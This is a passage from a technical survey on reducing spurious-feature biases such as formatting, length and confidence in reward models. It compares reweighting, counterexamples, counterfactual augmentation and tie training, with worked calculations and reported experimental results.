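After reweighting, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²), or 640, compared with 400 after removal. The standard error of the accuracy weight stays at 0.08, the same as with 640 balanced pairs, whereas removal raised it to 0.10.

Reweighting can't make up for a shortage of conflicting pairs, and it has no effect if there are none. If only 20 of the 1,000 pairs conflicted, each would need a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would fall to 78. One mislabelled conflicting pair would then count as much as 49 non-conflicting pairs.

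### When formatting accompanies accuracy

In the correlated version, accuracy still favours the chosen response in 65% of pairs and formatting in 80%. Accuracy favours it in 70% of the pairs where formatting does too, but in only 45% of the rest. Before reweighting, the fitted weights are 0.32 for accuracy and 1.30 for formatting.

Counting conflicting pairs four times as much as the others again subtracts log 4, or 1.39, from formatting's weight. That leaves it at −0.08, while accuracy's weight stays at 0.32. Formatting now slightly lowers a response's score, so the model gives the plainer of two equally accurate responses a 52% chance of being chosen.

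The developer equalised formatting's raw win rate by counting conflicting pairs four times as much as the others, but this is the wrong target when formatting is correlated with quality. Well-formatted responses are more accurate in this data, so they should win slightly more than half the time even if formatting itself counts for nothing. To bring formatting's weight to zero, conflicting pairs should count e^1.30, or about 3.7, times as much as the others. The better-formatted response would then still win in 52% of the weighted data.

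The error is small here because annotators did reward formatting. Suppose instead that they ignored it and chose the more accurate response 65% of the time, and that the better-formatted response was the more accurate one in 80% of pairs. The better-formatted response would then win 59% of the time because of its accuracy alone. Reweighting the pairs to bring that rate to 50% would push formatting's weight from zero to −0.36, introducing a bias against formatting that was not in the original data.

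In the correlated data, reweighting also reduces how often accuracy favours the chosen response, from 65% to 57.5%, because many of the pairs that lost weight were ones where the more accurate response had won. Accuracy's final fitted coefficient doesn't change, but training initially pushes the model towards accuracy only half as strongly. If training stops early, the model may learn less about accuracy than it would have without reweighting.

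To find the right ratio, the developer must estimate formatting's effect with accuracy held constant, which requires some measure of accuracy. An imperfect measure helps only partly. If a judge picked the wrong response as more accurate in a fifth of the correlated pairs, formatting's estimated weight would be 1.36, and a correction based on that estimate would leave formatting with a true weight of −0.05.

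Methods that don't weight pairs can make the same mistake. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) train a 7-billion-parameter reward model together with a 560-million-parameter one meant to absorb the preference for length. They add noise to the small model's input so it can learn little about meaning, combine the two scores during training, and use only the large model afterwards. In the simplest version, the combined margin is the sum of the two models' margins. If the developer first fitted the small model to formatting alone, it would give formatting a weight of 1.39 and leave the large model with a formatting weight of −0.08 in the correlated data, exactly as reweighting does. Training both together avoids fixing the small model's share in advance, but then the data determine only the total weight on formatting, not how the two models divide it.

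Developers can also penalise the spurious feature in the loss and adjust the strength of the penalty. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that a moderate penalty reduced length bias and gave the best accuracy on RewardBench. A much stronger penalty severely lowered accuracy, but a developer measuring only length bias would have preferred it because it reduced the bias further.

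### Weights from a model's measured response

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweight training pairs with a method they call patterning. They measure how each pair affects a reward model's performance on a benchmark, then use those measurements, rather than a named feature, to calculate the weights that should change that performance in a chosen direction.

They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on 74,508 public preference pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, which Liu and colleagues used to measure style bias. RM-Bench includes each answer in three styles, which are short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. The right answer has the richer style in easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in normal ones, and the plainer style in hard ones. The original model was right 87.6% of the time on easy comparisons and 42.4% on hard ones.

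The next step is to make many slightly different versions of the trained model by continuing to train it with added random noise, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. Some versions happen to do better on a given training pair, and some do better on the hard comparisons. If the same versions tend to do both, training more on that pair should help with hard comparisons. The susceptibility expresses this as a number:

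susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the benchmark split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

The covariance is taken across the versions of the model. A negative susceptibility means that giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on that split.

Each pair has one susceptibility for each split, and the researchers combine them into a weight:

weight = 1 + α × (pair's susceptibilities · C⁻¹ · target)

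The target lists the desired change in each loss, and α sets the strength. A pair that helps with hard comparisons often helps with normal ones too, and C measures how much the splits' susceptibilities overlap in this way across all pairs. This formula gives the reweighting with the smallest sum of squared adjustments among all the small reweightings that should produce the target change.

The simpler target was (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower loss on normal and hard ones. Raising the loss on easy comparisons deliberately removes the advantage the model gets from following style. Some weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the labels and used the weight's absolute value. They then trained a new model on the reweighted data.

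The finer target used fifteen losses, one for each difficulty level in each of five areas: chat, code, mathematics, harmful requests that a model should refuse, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs.

| Test | Original data | Three-loss target | Fifteen-loss target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
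| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

Both targets weakened the preference for rich style. Accuracy on normal comparisons, where style can't help, barely changed, so the models seem to have become less biased without getting much better at recognising right answers.

### Overcorrection in one area

Results for the three-loss target varied widely by area, which the averages don't show. In chat, the gap between easy and hard comparisons disappeared, with accuracy near 66% on both. In code, accuracy barely changed, remaining at 73.2% on easy comparisons and 29.4% on hard ones. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the gap reversed. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% when the right answer had the richer style, and was 89.1% when the wrong answer did.

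Wang and colleagues traced this failure to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one had more than twice as many words. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of them had negative weights, which trained the new model to prefer the refusal. Nearly all 2,112 pairs came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and paired a full answer to a harmless request with a brief refusal. Length is part of what makes such an answer useful, but the reweighting discounted much of it as bias.

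Because each pair has its own weight, the researchers could test this explanation by setting the weights of those pairs back to 1 and retraining. Accuracy on the easy comparisons in this area recovered from 52.2% to 83.0%, while overall accuracy on hard comparisons stayed at about 57%.

The fifteen-loss target largely prevented the failure without a special rule, since accuracy on those easy comparisons fell by only 1.7 points. But it swapped the labels of 18.1% of pairs, compared with 5.3% for the simpler target, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. It also reduced the influence of a large group of mathematics and reasoning pairs because they helped more with easy comparisons than with hard ones, even though they helped the model in general. The target improved results on RM-Bench, the benchmark that defines it, but worsened them on RewardBench 2, which suggests that some of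 the weights suit RM-Bench better than reward modelling.

A simpler scheme, which set weights from the difference in word count alone at a strength matched to patterning's, overcorrected far more. In a single run, accuracy fell to 46.3% on easy comparisons and rose to 72.0% on hard ones, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. The scheme was harsh because it gave negative weights to comparisons where the chosen response's lead in length was more than about 0.4 standard deviations above average. The researchers acknowledge that a gentler version might do better, so this result doesn't rule out simple weights based on length.

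The main patterning results also need some caution. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither is a fully independent test. The theory covers only small changes in the weights, but the changes here were large. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside an existing reward model, needs no training. It gained up to 13.2 points on hard comparisons, compared with 14.2 for the three-loss target, though on a different model.

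It may be worth computing the weights once and reusing them across a family of models. The three-loss weights from the 9-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. They raised it by only 2.8 points in a Llama model, with a standard error of 1.6.

### Learning weights from a trusted sample

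*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted comparisons to weight the training pairs. The method trains a reward model on weighted pairs, calculates how a small change in each pair's weight would have changed the model's loss on the trusted set, adjusts the weights and repeats. Patterning estimates a similar effect around a finished model, whereas this method tracks the effect through long stretches of training.

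They applied it to 155,577 Arena votes. The trusted set was 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labeled by qualified annotators or answer checks. On separate comparisons of the same kind, the average loss fell from 0.663 without reweighting to 0.557 with it. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the model trained on unweighted votes did only slightly better than guessing on these subjects.

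The researchers compared their weights with methods that score each pair's influence on the trusted set and keep only the best pairs. When TracIn, one of these methods, kept a tenth of the pairs, the share in which people had chosen the shorter response rose from 40% to 81%. This reversed the length bias in the data, even though TracIn doesn't explicitly select for length. Its test loss was 1.74, far worse than guessing. Length probably doesn't explain all of that loss, because another method reached 1.76 with a much smaller shift, to 57%.

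Driss and colleagues didn't test whether their weights reduced reliance on length or formatting. The method gives more weight to whatever lowers the loss on the trusted set, so if the better answers in that set also tend to be longer, the model can still learn to reward length. The method can also overfit the trusted set, and in some runs further adjustment raised the test loss.

*DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also learns weights for preference data, but mainly to deal with noisy labels. According to Wang and colleagues, it weights whole datasets rather than individual pairs, so it couldn't single out the conflicting pairs within a dataset.

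### Do weights still matter in a large network?

An older finding raises doubts about all these methods. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but it had almost vanished after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points.

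The reason is that a large network can fit every training example, so it doesn't have to get some wrong to get others right. Its margins then keep growing, and for a large margin m the loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying that loss by 4 gives e^(−(m − 1.39)), which is the same as reducing the margin by 1.39. This reduction matters when margins are near 2 but hardly at all when near 20. Xu, Ye and Ruan later gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

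In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why reweighting helps early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With equal weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With reweighting, it had improved on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, reweighting makes the network learn the rare and common distinctions at similar speeds but does not change the final result.

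Weights can have a lasting effect when the model can't fit every training example. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies retraining only a network's last layer, which has far fewer parameters than the full network. They find that the ratio of the weights should be larger than the ratio of the group sizes. If a fifth of the examples belong to the rare group and there are five examples for every parameter, their formula gives a weight ratio of 7, while the group sizes alone would give 4. With fewer than 2.5 examples per parameter, no weight makes the two groups' error rates equal. Weighting also beat removing examples in their analysis, especially when data were scarce.

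These results come from classification with rare and common classes, and conflicting preference pairs only resemble a rare class. But the results suggest that reward model training usually stops before the weights lose their effect. Wang and colleagues trained for a single pass, and their weights clearly changed models with up to 27 billion parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect took more than 100 passes to settle in BERT, which developers usually fine-tune for three or four. A developer who plans many passes could penalise large parameter values, which restored part of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, or remove pairs instead of reweighting them, which had a lasting effect.

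## Can added pairs teach the model to ignore the spurious feature?

Filtering and reweighting only change how much the existing comparisons count. If the better-formatted response won all of them, neither method can teach the model to prefer a plain, accurate answer to a polished, wrong one. The developer has to add pairs in which the plain, accurate answer wins.

### Counterexamples

The most direct addition is a counterexample, a pair in which the two features disagree and the label follows the intended one. Accuracy and formatting disagree in 410 of the thousand invented pairs. The better-formatted response wins 280 of these, and the more accurate response wins 130. Adding 150 pairs in which a plain, accurate response beats a polished, inaccurate one raises accuracy's total to 280 as well. The two fitted weights are then equal, at 1.00, and any further counterexample makes the weight on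 accuracy larger than the weight on formatting.

But too many counterexamples teach the model to penalise good formatting. The formatting weight reaches zero after 1,950 of them and becomes negative if more are added.

The Redwood researchers added counterexamples to training data in which two features had always agreed. For a classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose, a counterexample could be a passage of English code labeled as code. For both fine-tuned models and probes, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the training set. With the invented pairs, the number needed grows with the dataset, so one ten times as large would need 1,500 counterexamples instead of 150. The difference probably arises because the Redwood data contained no labels against the weaker feature, while the invented data contain 350 pairs in which the less accurate response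 won. A developer with noisy human votes therefore can't count on a fixed number being enough.

The researchers also added one missing combination in full. The classifier in the example would train on Spanish code, English prose and English code, and then be tested on Spanish prose. Across 663 combinations of features, this moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 units of log-odds. The classifier classified the remaining combination correctly in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the stronger feature started with a lead of more than about 12.7 units, or odds of roughly 330,000 to 1. Most failures involved safety behaviours such as lying. When the stronger feature was leetspeak, the extra data made hardly any difference.

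Part of the difficulty may be that three combinations still allow a wrong rule. "Label X for anything that is Spanish or code" fits all the training passages in the example but mislabels Spanish prose as code. Counterexamples from both missing combinations would rule out this rule.

### Editing the spurious feature into a response

Finding or writing counterexamples by hand takes a lot of work. Bharadwaj and colleagues made theirs by editing existing data, a technique called counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. Each new pair kept the original chosen response and used the rewritten response as the rejected one. They then fine-tuned reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary Arena comparisons to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

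Across the five features studied, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people favoured the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but by only 3.4 points for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Before the repair, the model favoured structured responses about as often as people did, and agreeable ones less often than people did. The new pairs always penalised the feature, so they pushed the model further from human preferences in both cases.

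The labels on such pairs are reliable only if the added feature doesn't itself improve the response. Adding jargon to a worse response is unlikely to make it the better one. But people usually preferred the structured version in Bharadwaj and colleagues' own tests, so a well-organised rewrite of the rejected response may sometimes be better than the chosen one.

The method could also introduce a new spurious feature. In the added pairs, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected response, so any trace of its style predicts the label. A reward model could learn to penalize that style along with the jargon. The evaluation would probably miss this because GPT-4o rewrote both responses in each test pair. Having GPT-4o also rewrite the chosen response, without adding jargon, would remove most of this signal.

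### Neutral pairs from other prompts

A developer can edit in only the features they have thought of. *RRM* (2025), by Tianqi Liu, Wei Xiong and colleagues, uses neutral pairs, which can be made without knowing the spurious feature in advance. Each pair puts two responses written for other prompts under the current prompt and labels them a tie. If the prompt asks about income tax and the responses are a recipe and a poem, neither helps the user, so the reward model should not prefer the recipe for its length or numbered steps.

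Such a pair can act on many spurious features at once, including ones that nobody has named. But the two responses usually differ in substance too, so training on the pair can also change the weights on intended features, as Moya and colleagues point out. For example, if the recipe is careful and the poem is careless, the tie also trains the model to ignore care in this case. This may do little harm if the model learns that care doesn't matter in an irrelevant answer, but it would do more if the effect carried over to relevant answers. Moya and colleagues couldn't test this in their linear model because its artificial data have no prompts.

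### Why a tie weakens only the spurious feature

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature. The developer includes each tie in both preference orders, or in one order picked at random, and leaves the DPO or reward model loss unchanged.

If m is the margin between the two responses, the average loss over both orders is

tie loss = ½ × log(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ × log(1 + e^m)

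This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the model scores the two responses equally, and it rises to 1.13 when the model scores either one 2 points higher.

If the responses are equally accurate, the margin is the formatting weight times the formatting difference. Changing the accuracy weight can't reduce this loss, so the tie changes only the formatting weight. In the thousand invented pairs, the formatting weight of 1.39 gives the better-formatted response an 80% chance of being chosen. The order that prefers the better-formatted response pushes the weight up with a strength of 0.2, and the other order pushes it down with a strength of 0.8. The net push is downward and shrinks to nothing as the weight approaches zero, so exact ties, unlike counterexamples, can't turn a preference for formatting into a dislike of it.

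The table shows the fitted weights after adding ties to the thousand pairs.

| Ties added | Accuracy weight | Formatting weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| 300 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 1,100 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 300 with twice the formatting difference | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The accuracy weight falls slightly because the model has to refit the original pairs with a smaller formatting weight. It also takes about 1,100 ties here to do what 150 counterexamples did. Doubling the contrast in formatting reduces the number of ties needed to about 300.

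Ties limit the formatting weight even when the data contain no conflicting pairs. In the 800 pairs left after filtering by score, nothing limited this weight, but with 800 ties added it would settle at 1.06. That is lower than the weight from the original data, which had 200 conflicting pairs, although formatting would still outweigh accuracy.

For small margins, Moya and colleagues derive an upper limit on the spurious weight that remains:

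remaining share ≤ ordinary share / (ordinary share + tie share × contrast ratio)

The ordinary share and the tie share are the proportions of ordinary pairs and ties in the training set. The contrast ratio is the average squared spurious difference in the ties divided by the same average in the ordinary pairs. If ties make up 30% of the data, the limit is 70% when the contrast ratio is 1 and 32% when it is 5. The formula assumes that the spurious features vary equally and independently, but the linear experiments matched it closely.

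Shrinking the weights on spurious features can also help correct the weights on intended ones. When the two kinds of feature are correlated, a model that relies on formatting may learn a distorted weight for accuracy. In one linear simulation, adding tied pairs reduced this distortion to about a fifth of what it was.

Moya and colleagues also added ties to the neural network experiment in which more data had left accuracy near 25% when the correlations were reversed. When ties made up a quarter of the training set, this accuracy rose to about 70%. The benefit was hard to see with small training sets because ordinary estimation error caused many of the mistakes.

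### Choosing between hotels

Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model from Meta, to choose the better of two hotels. A hotel's value depended on attributes such as price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, including street number, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on value but were closely correlated with it in the 5,000 training pairs. The researchers then tested the model on hotels with that correlation removed or reversed.

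The researchers made ties by pairing hotels of nearly equal value. In an informative tie, one hotel got the most attractive version of all seven details and the other got the least attractive. In an uninformative tie, the details followed the small remaining difference in value, so they differed little between the two hotels. Ties made up 30% of every training set that included them.

| Ties added | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
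|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Uninformative | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Mostly uninformative, 10% informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| Informative | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points when the correlation was reversed, without lowering accuracy on the original kind of data. But uninformative ties produced more than half of that gain, and the two kinds did about equally well when the correlation was removed. A strong contrast therefore has an advantage mainly when the correlation is reversed.

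The reversed test may also make the repair look more complete than it is. With informative ties, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed, though a model that ignored the seven details should do equally well on both. One explanation is that reversal keeps appearance tied to value. Two hotels of similar value then look similar, so a weak preference for large lobbies rarely changes the choice. When the details are random, a slightly better hotel can look much worse, and the same weak preference can cause a mistake. If so, the 82.9% is the better guide to how much of the preference remains.

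In a separate series of runs, the first 10% of ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making half the training set ties. The ties in these experiments were only approximate, which the theory allows if the two responses differ much more in spurious features than in quality. The larger the quality difference, the more a tie also teaches the model to ignore quality.

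### Choosing which ties to add

If the model already scores two tied responses equally, training on them changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning*, by Moya and colleagues, therefore asks which ties are worth adding. It measures a model's reliance on spurious features by the average square of their contribution to the margin, and estimates how much each tie would reduce it:

predicted reduction = strength of the tie's push × how directly the resulting change opposes the current reliance

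How strongly a tie pushes the model depends on the margin the model gives between the two responses. The effect on the model's reliance on spurious features depends on the direction of that push and on how much the rest of the training data counteracts it. For example, suppose a model favours both length and headings, and a tie compares a much longer response with one that has slightly more headings. If the model prefers the longer response, the tie lowers the weight on length but raises the weight on headings, so some ties can increase the total reliance on spurious features.

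In the linear model, the researchers added ties one at a time and refitted the weights. The formula correctly predicted the direction of the change for 99.8% of ties. It requires detailed calculations about the trained model, so they also tried a rule that needs less computation, which is to train once without ties and then pick the ties with the largest margins, ignoring sign. They prove that this is the best rule based on margins alone if the spurious differences follow a particular normal distribution. In the linear model, 100 ties picked this way worked as well as about 300 picked at random.

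The researchers then built a harder version of the hotel task. When Llama-3.2-1B trained without ties, it was right only 30.5% of the time under reversed correlations. Each tie paired a hotel with a copy of itself whose seven irrelevant details came from another hotel, so the two had exactly the same value. The developer had 5,000 ordinary pairs and could choose from 2,000 ties.

| Ties added | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
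|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 30.5% |
| 500 at random | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.9% | 92.1% |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 95.3% |

Here the two tests give similar results, which is better evidence that the model stopped relying on the irrelevant details.

A second task used real responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. The safe response was always the preferred one, and the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis so that it usually had more of them. They made each tie by deleting the emojis from a copy of the safe response. Selecting 500 ties by margin gave 68.4% accuracy when the correlation was reversed, compared with 59.3% for random selection. Using all 2,000 ties raised accuracy only to 75.5%, compared with 84.0% when emojis carried no information, so the model still relied partly on them. Accuracy on the original kind of data fell from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is expected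 when a model relies less on emojis, because they still help predict the preferred response in that data.

Moya and colleagues trained these models from scratch on ordinary pairs and ties together. When they instead continued training the model that had already learned the spurious details, accuracy under reversed correlations reached only 80.2%, even with all 2,000 hotel ties. That model's average squared margin on a separate set of ties rose from 27.4 to 32.8, compared with 0.48 for the model trained from scratch. Adding ties in a short final round of training may therefore be a poor substitute for retraining.

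Selecting ties by margin is riskier when some of the tied responses actually differ in quality. A large margin may mean that the model gives too much weight to a spurious feature, but it may also reflect a real difference in quality that the developer missed, in which case picking the largest margins would collect the mistaken ties. The hotel and emoji tasks avoid this problem because the researchers kept the substance of each response fixed. With natural pairs, a developer could use margins to decide which ties to check again before training on them.

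### Who can certify a tie?

Ties are needed because annotators' judgement failed, but labelling a tie seems to require that same judgement. If annotators prefer confident answers because they can't tell which answer is right, they also can't reliably tell when two answers are equally right.

In an online discussion of tie training, a commenter said that when responses look good at a glance, a more careful judge may come closer to true quality but make many of the same mistakes. One of the researchers replied that ties can't take a model beyond the best judgement available. They can still reduce its reliance on first impressions and on any other spurious features that differ between the tied responses.

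A small calculation shows where the improvement stops. Suppose that a careful judge still gives each point of confident wording as much credit as half a point of accuracy. This judge will call two responses equal when one is a point more confident and half a point less accurate. The model's margin on that tie is

margin = confidence weight − ½ × accuracy weight

Training pushes the margin towards zero, so it pulls the confidence weight towards half the accuracy weight instead of towards zero. This would improve a model that had given confidence more weight than the judge did, but it would worsen one that had given it less, because the ties would teach it the judge's bias.

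If the judge must pick the better of two nearly equal responses, even a small bias can decide the choice, and the confident response will tend to win. Letting the judge declare a tie, and labeling tied pairs at random, at least keeps that bias from determining the label. Developers may already have many such pairs, like the near-ties that Bai and colleagues dropped.

Deleting the headings and bold text from an answer leaves its facts unchanged, so a developer can tell that the two versions are equally accurate without knowing whether the answer is right. The developer would only have to check that the plain version is still easy to read. The objection therefore barely applies to ties for formatting or emojis.

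It applies more strongly to confidence and agreement with the user, because editing them can change what a response claims. Replacing "you're right" with "that's a common misconception" turns a true answer into a false one, or the reverse. A developer could start with questions that have known answers, such as mathematics problems, and pair a confident correct solution with a hesitant correct one. The developer would then know that the two are equally accurate, but nobody has shown that a model made indifferent to confidence in mathematics would stay indifferent when it gives medical advice.
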